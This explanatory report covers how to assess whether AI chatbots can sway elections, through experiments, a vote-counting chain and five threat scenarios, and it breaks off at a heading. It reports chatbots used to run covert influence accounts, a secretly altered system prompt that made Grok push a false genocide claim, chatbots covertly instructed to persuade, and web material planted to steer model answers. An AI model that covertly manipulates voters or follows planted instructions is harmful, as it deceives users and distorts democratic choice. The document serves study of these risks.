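# Assessing the threat that AI chatbots pose to democracy through persuasion

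## What a persuasion risk assessment measures

A persuasion risk assessment examines whether AI chatbots could change enough political opinions, by objectionable enough means, to damage a democracy. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that holds a conversation with its user, usually in writing. These chatbots run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to almost anything a person types. Whoever offers a chatbot to the public can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. The provider can instruct it to be brief and polite, or to talk people out of supporting a higher minimum wage.

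Few people now dispute that chatbots can change minds. People who have just talked with a chatbot that argues for a policy support the policy more, on average, than people who have not, but so do people who have just watched a campaign advertisement. For chatbots to endanger democracy, many voters would have to have such conversations, the change would have to last until election day and alter votes, and ordinary campaigning would have to be unable to do the same. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) built their assessment around this gap between changing minds and endangering democracy. They observed that researchers in universities and AI companies had concentrated on how persuasive a chatbot is once someone is talking to it, and had left out the cost of getting people to talk to it.

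### Experiments and the units of an effect

Most of the evidence comes from randomized experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for a position, while the control group gets no persuasive message and might instead watch a video about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation. The average difference is the effect. It is a net figure, so an effect of five in a hundred could mean that five people moved towards the chatbot's side, or that ten moved towards it and five moved away.

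In a survey experiment, participants sign up for a study, have the conversation because the study requires it, and answer questions afterwards. A field experiment randomizes people in their ordinary surroundings or during their ordinary use of a product, where they can ignore the message. This difference affects how well a result applies outside the experiment. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain on chatbot experiments by Lin and colleagues pointed out that the participants had volunteered, they knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot, and nobody had measured how they voted.

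Researchers report effects in three units. Percentage points measure a change in the share of people who hold a position. If 40% of the control group and 45% of the chatbot group support a policy, the effect is 5 percentage points. Scale points measure a change in an average rating. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that in the American trials by Lin and colleagues, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Standard deviations express the same change relative to the spread of people's answers, so researchers can compare studies that use different scales.

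Suppose a control group rates a candidate at 50 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the chatbot group averages 54. The effect is 4 scale points, or 4/20 = 0.2 standard deviations. Converting it to percentage points requires an assumption about how the ratings are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and a rating above 50 counts as support, the share of supporters rises from 50% to about 58%, an effect of 8 percentage points. If the control group had averaged 30, the same four-point shift would have raised support from about 16% to about 21%.

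Confusing scale points with percentage points can badly inflate a result. In one of the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations raised an index of three five-point questions by 0.363 scale points, which could be misread as 36 percentage points. The share of people agreeing with one of those questions rose by about 13 percentage points. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) uses "scale points" for shares of people, so its 0.203 does mean 20.3 percentage points.

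### Receiving a message and accepting it

The idea that organizes the assessment is older than chatbots. Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, set out a theory of how people turn what they hear from politicians and the media into opinions. A person must first receive a message, which means being exposed to it and understanding it, and only then can the person accept or reject it. Psychologists had worked with a similar division since the 1960s; Chaiken (1980) traces it to William McGuire, who separated reception of a message from yielding to it. As a formula:

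**chance that a message changes an opinion = chance of receiving it × chance of accepting it once received**

In Zaller's account, people who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept one that clashes with their leanings, because they know enough to notice the clash. In an invented example, a message runs against its audience's leanings. Among close followers of politics, 80% receive it and 10% of those accept it, so 8% change their minds. Among casual followers, 50% receive it and 30% of those accept it, so 15% change their minds. Among people who ignore politics, only 10% receive it and 50% of those accept it, so 5% change their minds.

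In a survey experiment, almost everyone receives the message, so the first chance is roughly one for all three groups. With the numbers above, the experiment would find that people who ignore politics are the easiest to persuade, at 50%, although a real campaign would persuade fewer of them than of either other group. Such an experiment is a sound way to measure acceptance, but it doesn't measure the effect on an electorate, which also depends on who receives the message.

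*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested Zaller's theory on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought almost entirely over a free trade agreement with the United States. Even then, only about half of the respondents could say which parties wanted closer ties with the United States. Among the third of voters who knew most about the campaign, 65% could, compared with 30% of the third who knew least, so reception varied much as Zaller had predicted. His account of acceptance did worse, because well-informed voters were no better than others at matching the parties' messages to their own values. But the results did not undermine the division of persuasion into reception and acceptance, and an assessment of chatbots needs that division, not the details of who resists.

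Zaller held that people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind, and that recent ones come to mind most easily. The handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* lists these as two of the theory's four axioms. A survey given minutes after a chatbot conversation will therefore pick up the effect of arguments that are merely recent, along with any lasting effect. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defended the core of his model but accepted evidence that party supporters repeat their leaders' positions in surveys while giving those positions little weight when they choose whom to vote for. A chatbot that changes someone's survey answer on a policy may therefore not change their vote.

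### From one conversation to an election

Putting these gaps in order gives a chain of multiplications:

**votes changed = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share that lasts × share that becomes a vote**

"People reached" are those who see an invitation to talk with the chatbot, or who already use a chatbot that someone has instructed to persuade them. The effect per conversation means the effect in real life, so an assessor who takes it from a survey experiment has to multiply the measured effect by a discount factor, the share that should remain outside the study. The table shows one worked example of the chain, using only invented numbers.

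| Factor | Invented value | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 people |
| Share who engage | 1% | 100,000 conversations |
| Effect per conversation | 10 percentage points | 10,000 changed opinions |
| Share that lasts | 40% | 4,000 opinions still changed on election day |
| Share that becomes a vote | 25% | 1,000 votes |

The significance of a thousand votes depends on how many the same money would have won if spent another way. Suppose it would have bought advertisements that all ten million people see, and that these win two votes per 10,000 viewers. The advertisements would win 2,000 votes, twice as many as the chatbot. A chatbot twice as persuasive would only match them. If 10% of people engaged with the original chatbot instead of 1%, it would win 10,000 votes, five times as many as the advertisements.

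The early factors can realistically vary widely. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. The ordinary campaign in the comparison also has a small effect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, estimates that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. A chatbot does not need to be exceptionally persuasive to exceed that, provided people talk to it.

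The chain is a simplification, and some of what it omits could change the answer. It treats the factors as if they described the same people, but those who accept an invitation to discuss immigration with a chatbot may be unusually open to persuasion, or may already agree with the chatbot. It also includes only one campaign. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) extended the two-step model to citizens who hear two opposing messages, as they normally do in an election. If both sides use chatbots of similar quality, much of the effect may cancel out. The chain also omits harm that occurs without changing anyone's vote. People who suspect that any message might come from a covert campaign may stop believing honest sources, even if no campaign ever persuaded them of anything.

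### Persuasion and manipulation

A large estimated effect would not by itself show that anything had gone wrong. As Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep their authority, and ideally voters weigh the evidence for several views and change their minds when the better argument calls for it. Persuasion here means any change in what someone thinks or does that results from communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their reasoning. A chatbot manipulates a voter if it makes up figures on the cost of a tax plan or poses as a worried neighbour, but not if it changes the voter's mind with accurate figures. The size of an effect does not show whether manipulation produced it, so an assessor has to judge the means separately.

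### Where the concern came from

Concern about automated political persuasion grew out of research on covert campaigns on social media. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists, held more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They defined influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions, whether or not the content is true. They expected language models to make propaganda cheaper to write and harder to detect, and thought the models might make new tactics possible, such as one-on-one chatbots. They listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way of spreading its output, and an audience that comes to believe it. The last two are close to Zaller's receiving and accepting.

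The same authors acknowledged that little could be said about the impact of influence operations. Analysts mostly counted clicks and shares, which are poor measures of changed opinions, and often had no comparison group. One study they cite did compare Twitter users who had interacted with accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes. That is some reason not to assume that a well-funded campaign is effective, though those accounts could not hold millions of individual conversations.

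Two other papers warned of risks further in the future. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a user who messages a virtual romantic partner after a televised debate, and the conversation drifts towards doubts about one candidate. Its definition of AI persuasion does not require intent, so it also covers a chatbot that changes people's beliefs by accident. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists "persuasion and manipulation" among nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, along with offensive hacking and help with acquiring weapons. It describes a model that can shape people's beliefs, even convince them of falsehoods, and get them to do things they otherwise would not, but it does not specify the level at which this capability becomes dangerous.

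In December 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed that developers prepare strong safeguards for the point at which AI dramatically raises the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured as the number of people who change their view or their vote per dollar spent. This tripwire is defined relative to ordinary campaigning. Karnofsky presented it as a sketch and conceded that the damage from a manipulated election is hard to quantify.

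The experiments available by then could not show how close that line was. In much of the early political work surveyed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), participants read one short argument or article by a model and then gave their opinion. In one large study, a single message shifted policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group, and propaganda articles by GPT-3, an early model, were almost as persuasive as human-written ones. In a conversation, a chatbot can also answer objections and adapt to the person. Chen and colleagues suspected in 2025 that the single-message studies therefore understated the risk, since research on door-to-door canvassing often finds long conversations especially persuasive. They may have been only partly right, because in an experiment covered by PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals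 flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), interactive chats moved attitudes no more than one generic message did.

Testing chatbots in conversation would not have been enough to measure the risk. Many studies that did so never compared the conversations with real campaign material, and OpenAI's safety assessment of its o1 model relied mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive a text was, which rarely track how much it changes people's minds. Almost none of this work accounted for people who would never have started the conversation. Chen and colleagues therefore compared chatbot conversations with real advertisements, questioned participants again five weeks later, and paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms to see how many people would talk to a political chatbot when no study required it.

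## Choosing the threat scenario

Chen and colleagues designed their study around a campaign that openly invites voters to talk with a political chatbot. The study is much less informative about other threats, such as fake accounts on social media or a company that secretly adjusts its own chatbot. An assessor therefore has to specify the actor, the channel it uses to reach people, the audience, and the goal before measuring anything.

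Each choice determines part of the test. The actor determines the budget and who can change the chatbot's instructions. The channel determines how long the messages can be and whether people choose to read them. The audience determines whom to recruit, and the goal determines what to ask them afterwards. Suppose a foreign government wants young opponents of its favoured candidate to stay at home on election day. A researcher who recruits adults of all ages and asks how much they like the candidate could find no effect even if the operation worked, because people can decide not to vote without changing their opinion of any candidate.

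A vague scenario also makes it easy to use an effect size measured in a different channel. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved political attitudes further than elite competitive debaters did. But the AI's replies averaged 294 words, far more than people expect in a text message. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and a human's writing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points and its lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. The effect measured under these limits is the better guide for a text-message campaign. The experiment restricted length and speed together, but a real texting chatbot could reply at once, so even this estimate may be a little too low.

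### Campaigns that text voters

In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centers that local people did not want. His team used AI chatbots to text voters anyway, which he said was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

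The campaign controls the script, the list of phone numbers and the budget, but it cannot make anyone reply. Getting replies is the weakest step in the scenario, and AI does not obviously make it easier. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that volunteers already hold two-way conversations by text. The chatbot saves the volunteers' labour, but a voter who ignores a volunteer's message can ignore a chatbot's too. Thousands of conversations a day is the number the chatbot could handle, and a conversation in which a voter merely names a concern may not persuade anyone.

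A texting campaign's effect can easily be too small to detect by texting a random half of the voter list and surveying everyone. If 2% of voters reply and the conversation wins over 10% of those, the effect across the whole texted group is 0.2 percentage points, which would take roughly a million people in each group to detect. It is more practical to measure the reply rate and the conversation's effect separately, by counting replies and then randomly giving the people who reply either the persuasive conversation or one about something unrelated. Comparing people who reply with people who don't would be a mistake, because the two groups probably differed before the campaign texted them.

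### Covert networks of automated accounts

An operator who hides behind fake accounts doesn't need voters to agree to a political conversation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. By this definition, the agents also adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older networks of automated accounts posted similar messages on rigid schedules, which helped platforms find them. A swarm could instead make an opinion look popular among many people who seem unconnected.

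Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. Their main historical example is again Russia's Internet Research Agency. In its 2016 Twitter operation, which relied on human operators, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back, but it is less clear that AI would spread the content beyond that 1%.

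AI developers have documented operations with some features of a swarm. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for clients. The operation reached tens of thousands of real accounts, and Claude made tactical decisions about how to engage with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later, larger network in which a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news websites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little observable engagement.

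Anthropic and OpenAI both grade such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic placed the French network in Category Two and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, whose material a local radio station broadcast daily, in Category Four. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI describes accounts of probable Chinese origin that criticised American tariffs, which it placed only in Category One. The grades measure how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it.

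Distribution seems to matter more than the writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to a Russian network who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six different accounts each posted one of them. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. This is only one batch, but it fits Anthropic's observation that the operations with the widest real audiences were those that state media carried.

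A high rating can also have little to do with AI. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind a sham research centre in Latin America and rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but that local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the centre's published research.

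The cases that AI developers publish are a skewed sample. Developers see only operations that use their models and that they detect, sometimes before any audience exists, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot follow an operation once it goes live. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The effort used AI models running on its own equipment, which American developers cannot monitor. The low engagement in the published cases is therefore only weak evidence about undetected operations.

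To measure persuasion here, a researcher would need a platform's data on which real people saw the posts, and a comparable group who did not. Other goals require measuring other outcomes. If the operator wants to make a fringe view look common, the researcher should ask people what they think others believe. If the operator wants to harass critics into silence, the researcher should check whether those critics stop posting.

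### A widely used chatbot with secret instructions

The company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, and it controls both the system prompt and the training. The clearest public example of what this control allows involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, Grok posts a public reply whenever a user tags its account. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for those replies to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

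For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white minority is the victim of a genocide. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* (Wiggers, 2025) reported such replies to dozens of posts, including posts on unrelated subjects. When a baseball podcast asked for the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave them and then wrote about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

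When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reported. Chatbots often give false accounts of their own workings, but xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's prompt. Musk, who comes from South Africa, had publicly accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". The topic was also in the news because the Trump administration had welcomed 59 white South Africans as refugees that week, according to The Independent's *Musk's company now claims Grok's lies of a nonexistent 'white genocide'* (2025).

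After a backlash, Grok's account began deleting the replies. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies and said that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

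The episode is good evidence that one edit can alter a chatbot's public replies within hours, and that a company's own controls can fail to prevent it. It is poor evidence that such an edit persuades people, because journalists didn't measure whether the replies changed readers' beliefs, and the replies were so out of place that users noticed at once. A more careful operator would wait for the topic to come up naturally, but it often doesn't. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot secretly instructed to argue about universal basic income never mentioned the policy to 40% of its users. The operator's biggest obstacle is thus a shortage of suitable conversations, and measuring that shortage requires a field experiment in which people use the chatbot for their own purposes.

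A government could try to get the same result by pressuring the company. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* covers one such effort in the United States. Two First Amendment experts told Platformer that the companies were on solid legal ground if they resisted. Companies in other countries may not have that protection.

### Planted material

Outsiders who cannot change a chatbot's instructions can still try to influence it by publishing web pages for it to find when it searches for an answer, or by filling the web with text that developers may later use to train new models. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so they are probably meant for the software that collects training text. This is evidence of an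 attempt to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the attempt works.

Chatbots sometimes repeat planted material. In July 2024 the ratings company NewsGuard found that ten leading models repeated claims from one Russian operation about 32% of the time, according to Lawfare. The BBC's *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026) describes a simple way to get chatbots to repeat misinformation. The reporter says companies are exploiting this method on a massive scale.

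The most useful recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compared chatbots with ordinary web search. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, and the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

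Google objected that such questions are rare. That is a fair point about reach, since the test showed what happens when someone asks about a planted story, not how many people ask. The threat depends on both a user raising the subject and a chatbot repeating the story. The risk is probably greatest on obscure topics. In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. An assessor should therefore put realistic questions to chatbots before and after a story is planted, and find out how often real users ask them.

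American politicians have begun trying to influence chatbots' answers by more open means. Six months before the 2026 midterms, NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists and found that few had started. American Bridge, a liberal group, was publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form chatbots could easily search. Two former analytics chiefs from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign had built Caucus AI, a tool that records what Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT say about candidates and which sources they use. Strategists advised candidates to put clearly written facts on their websites, and to post on YouTube for Gemini and on X for Grok. According to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), Run For Something, a progressive group, built a similar tracking tool after wondering what ChatGPT was saying about its 400 or so endorsed candidates. Some operatives told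 NOTUS that their early efforts had been somewhat fruitful, but that is much weaker evidence than a measured change in chatbots' answers or in votes.

### A slant that nobody intended

Politicians care about these answers because voters have started to rely on them. The New Republic recounts a *New York Times* story of 4 July 2026 about people who asked chatbots for help with their ballots. A Californian Democrat uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked who fitted his values, and it helped him narrow the governor's race to two candidates. A woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked whom to vote for. If the answers favour one side, they could shift votes without anyone running a campaign.

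In this scenario, voters start the conversation themselves and want advice, so reaching them is not the obstacle. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's faults consistently favour one side. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four major chatbots and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines very different faults. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, but this does not establish a slant, because errors that hurt both parties equally would misinform voters without helping either side.

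Language can introduce a more consistent tilt. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, researchers found that models answered questions about China's government more positively in Chinese than in English, which they attributed to the government's hold over Chinese media. This comes close to planting, but it can happen without the developers intending it. To test for unintended slant, researchers need to ask matched questions about both sides many times, then run an experiment to see whether any slant changes users' choices.

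The table sets the five scenarios side by side.

| Scenario | What the actor controls | Weakest link | Evidence that it happens | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts | Script, contact list, budget | Voters replying | Campaigns' use in 2026 | Reply rate, then effect on those who reply |
| Covert accounts | Accounts and posts | Real people seeing the posts | Many operations, mostly with little engagement | Real audience, and its opinions against a comparable group's |
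| Secret instructions | System prompt and training | Natural openings for the topic | Grok, May 2025 | Field experiment in ordinary use |
| Planted material | Web pages | A chatbot repeating it to someone who asks | Planting, and some false answers | Answers before and after, and how often people ask |
| Unintended slant | No deliberate actor | Faults that all favour one side | Errors in election answers; tilt by language | Matched questions, then an experiment on users |

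## Measuring the effect of one conversation

In most of these scenarios, an assessor needs to know how much one conversation changes a person's views. A survey experiment can measure this, but the result depends heavily on the design. A chatbot that beats a human opponent in one experiment can tie or lose in another with a different issue, control group or opponent. The two experiments that Chen and colleagues ran for their 2025 assessment show where these choices matter.

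For Study 1, the researchers recruited 5,198 people in December 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The aim was to persuade them that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. A control group watched an unrelated video. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. The rest talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself to about half of them as an AI and to the others as Nicole, a schoolteacher from El Paso. The researchers prompted it to use simple language, ask people what they thought and show compassion, and gave it rebuttals to three common objections. In a typical conversation, the participant wrote about 100 words and the chatbot about 260.

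The disguise made no difference, so Chen and colleagues combined the two chatbot groups. On average, the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. Both differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

### Issue and direction

Study 1 tested only one side of one issue. The chatbot might have done well only because this policy has good arguments that few people have heard, or because Claude argues better for liberal positions than conservative ones. Chen and colleagues therefore used three issues in Study 2, in March 2025, and had the chatbot take the conservative side on one. They recruited 5,267 people, switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share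 of people who supported the position.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for illegal immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| No increase in the minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Restroom access for transgender people by gender identity | 6.0 | 9.8 |

If the researchers had tested only the restroom policy, they would have concluded that advertisements beat chatbots. On the minimum wage, the chatbot did better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Across all three issues, the difference between chatbots and advertisements was about a tenth of a percentage point. On the full five-point scale, advertisements did better by 0.059 points.

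Researchers also have to decide whether every participant hears the same side. In Study 2, everyone assigned to an issue heard the same side, including people who already agreed with it. Those people could not move much further towards it, which lowers the average effect, but a real campaign would reach some of them too. Researchers can instead have the chatbot argue against each participant's view, as Chen and colleagues did in a November 2025 experiment. This measures how well a chatbot converts opponents. The choice can affect comparisons as well as averages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly favourable.

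Having a chatbot argue against each person's own view can also make it look more persuasive than it is. Some people give an extreme first answer because they misread the question or clicked carelessly, and their second answer will tend to be more moderate whatever happens in between. If researchers only compared answers before and after the conversation, they would count this drift as persuasion. The control group drifts in the same way, so subtracting its change removes the error, provided the researchers score its answers as if a chatbot had argued against those people's views too.

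### The control group

A control group that watches an unrelated video shows how answers would have changed without the conversation. But people in the chatbot group also spent several minutes typing about the issue, and thinking about it may have changed some of their answers regardless of what the chatbot wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, which accounts for the effect of chatting but not for the effect of thinking about the issue.

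Neither kind of control accounts for participants who answer to please the researchers. Someone who has just heard one side argued at length can guess which answer the researchers hope for, while someone who has watched an unrelated video cannot. Questioning participants again much later is a partial check. Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a small effect after five to ten months, which they think would be hard to explain as a wish to please.

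Accidents can also weaken a comparison. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues in August 2025, a technical fault made the advertisement against a higher minimum wage appear as a blank page. The researchers moved the people who saw the blank page into the control group and used the advertisement's effect from Study 2 instead. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced that estimate from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The chatbots' lead on that issue therefore depends partly on this adjustment and is less certain than a lead measured within one experiment.

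### Ratings of persuasiveness

Asking people to rate how persuasive a message is costs less than measuring whether it changes their views. OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it classified political persuasion by its o1 model as a "medium risk", and Chen and colleagues warned that the true risk could therefore be much higher or much lower.

Ratings of persuasiveness mislead partly because people admire arguments for what they already believe. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants found a chatbot more persuasive when it shared their opinion, whether favourable or critical. Their opinions actually changed in a substantially different pattern. Someone who already agrees with a message may rate it highly without changing their opinion at all, so a developer who relied on ratings could mistake a chatbot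 that pleases supporters for one that wins over opponents.

Measuring opinions before and after a message avoids this problem but does not guarantee a good experiment. Anthropic measured opinions this way in 2024, and Chen and colleagues still found faults in the study's design. Repeat participants were far more common among people who read human-written arguments than among those who read AI-written ones. Anthropic also compared human and AI arguments across different claims instead of within each claim. If the AI got easier claims, it would look more persuasive than it was.

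### Simulated listeners

Some tests use no human participants. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into donating money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to trick another model into saying a codeword. These tests are fast and cheap, and they let developers study scams without deceiving real people.

They also rank models very differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests, seven of which used a simulated listener, on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was only 0.25, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. For the five most advanced models, which matter most for safety decisions, the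 average was zero.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument, but it refused every game of MakeMeSay, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored those refusals as zero persuasion. In another test, models had to argue for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A developer could read a low score on such a test as evidence that a model cannot manipulate people, when the model had declined to try.

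Researchers have to compare simulated listeners with real ones to learn whether a particular test is wrong about people, because the disagreement does not show this. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) made this comparison using an online forum whose users confirm when a reply has changed their view. The strongest signs of a persuasive reply were the same for models and people. But new content and assertive language swayed people more, while models were swayed more by replies that stayed close to the topic and had tidy formatting. Models also underweighted emotional appeals.

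Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message. About half barely moved, and the others shifted a good deal early on and then drifted partly back. Ordinary simulated listeners did not reproduce these patterns, scoring about 65 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real participants. A simulator that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81. However, another language model awarded these scores. The choice of simulated listener also matters in practice, because it changed which persuader looked best.

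*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated participants matched people's changes of opinion only when given realistic starting views. Researchers would still have to find out what real people's starting views are. Simulated participants may be good enough for deciding which models to test in a proper experiment, but they can't provide the effect per conversation needed to calculate the effect on an election.

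### Dropout and follow-up

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if more people leave one group than another. In Study 1, 5,150 of the 5,198 participants answered the questions right after the conversation or video. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), which reports the study's publication in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, also gives the figure of 5,150. Only 0.2% of the control group in Study 1 left, compared with 2.3% of the people who talked with "Nicole". In Study 2, 2.9% of those assigned to talk about restrooms left, compared with 0.1% of the control group.

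Dropout can make a chatbot appear persuasive even if it persuades nobody. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 supporters of a policy, but 30 opponents in the chatbot group get annoyed and quit. Supporters are then 500 of the remaining 970, or 51.5%, so the chatbot appears to have raised support by 1.5 percentage points. An error of that size would matter for the restroom issue, where the measured effect was 6 points, but it would hardly change the 20-point effect on college fees, where dropout was also lower.

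Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants in each experiment after pairing them with a partner. In their first two experiments, people talking with human persuaders dropped out more often than people talking with AI. They therefore recalculated AI's advantage under the assumptions about who had left that were least favourable to AI, and AI was still more persuasive.

Far more people drop out before a follow-up survey. Only 3,412 participants in Study 1, about two-thirds of the original sample, answered again after five weeks. Dropout was fairly even this time, ranging from 32% in the control group to 36% among people who saw the teacher's video, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. Chen and colleagues found that those who returned were still similar across groups in their earlier political views, age and sex, which is reassuring, but they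 could not check traits that the survey didn't cover.

### The verdict in 2025, and why it changed

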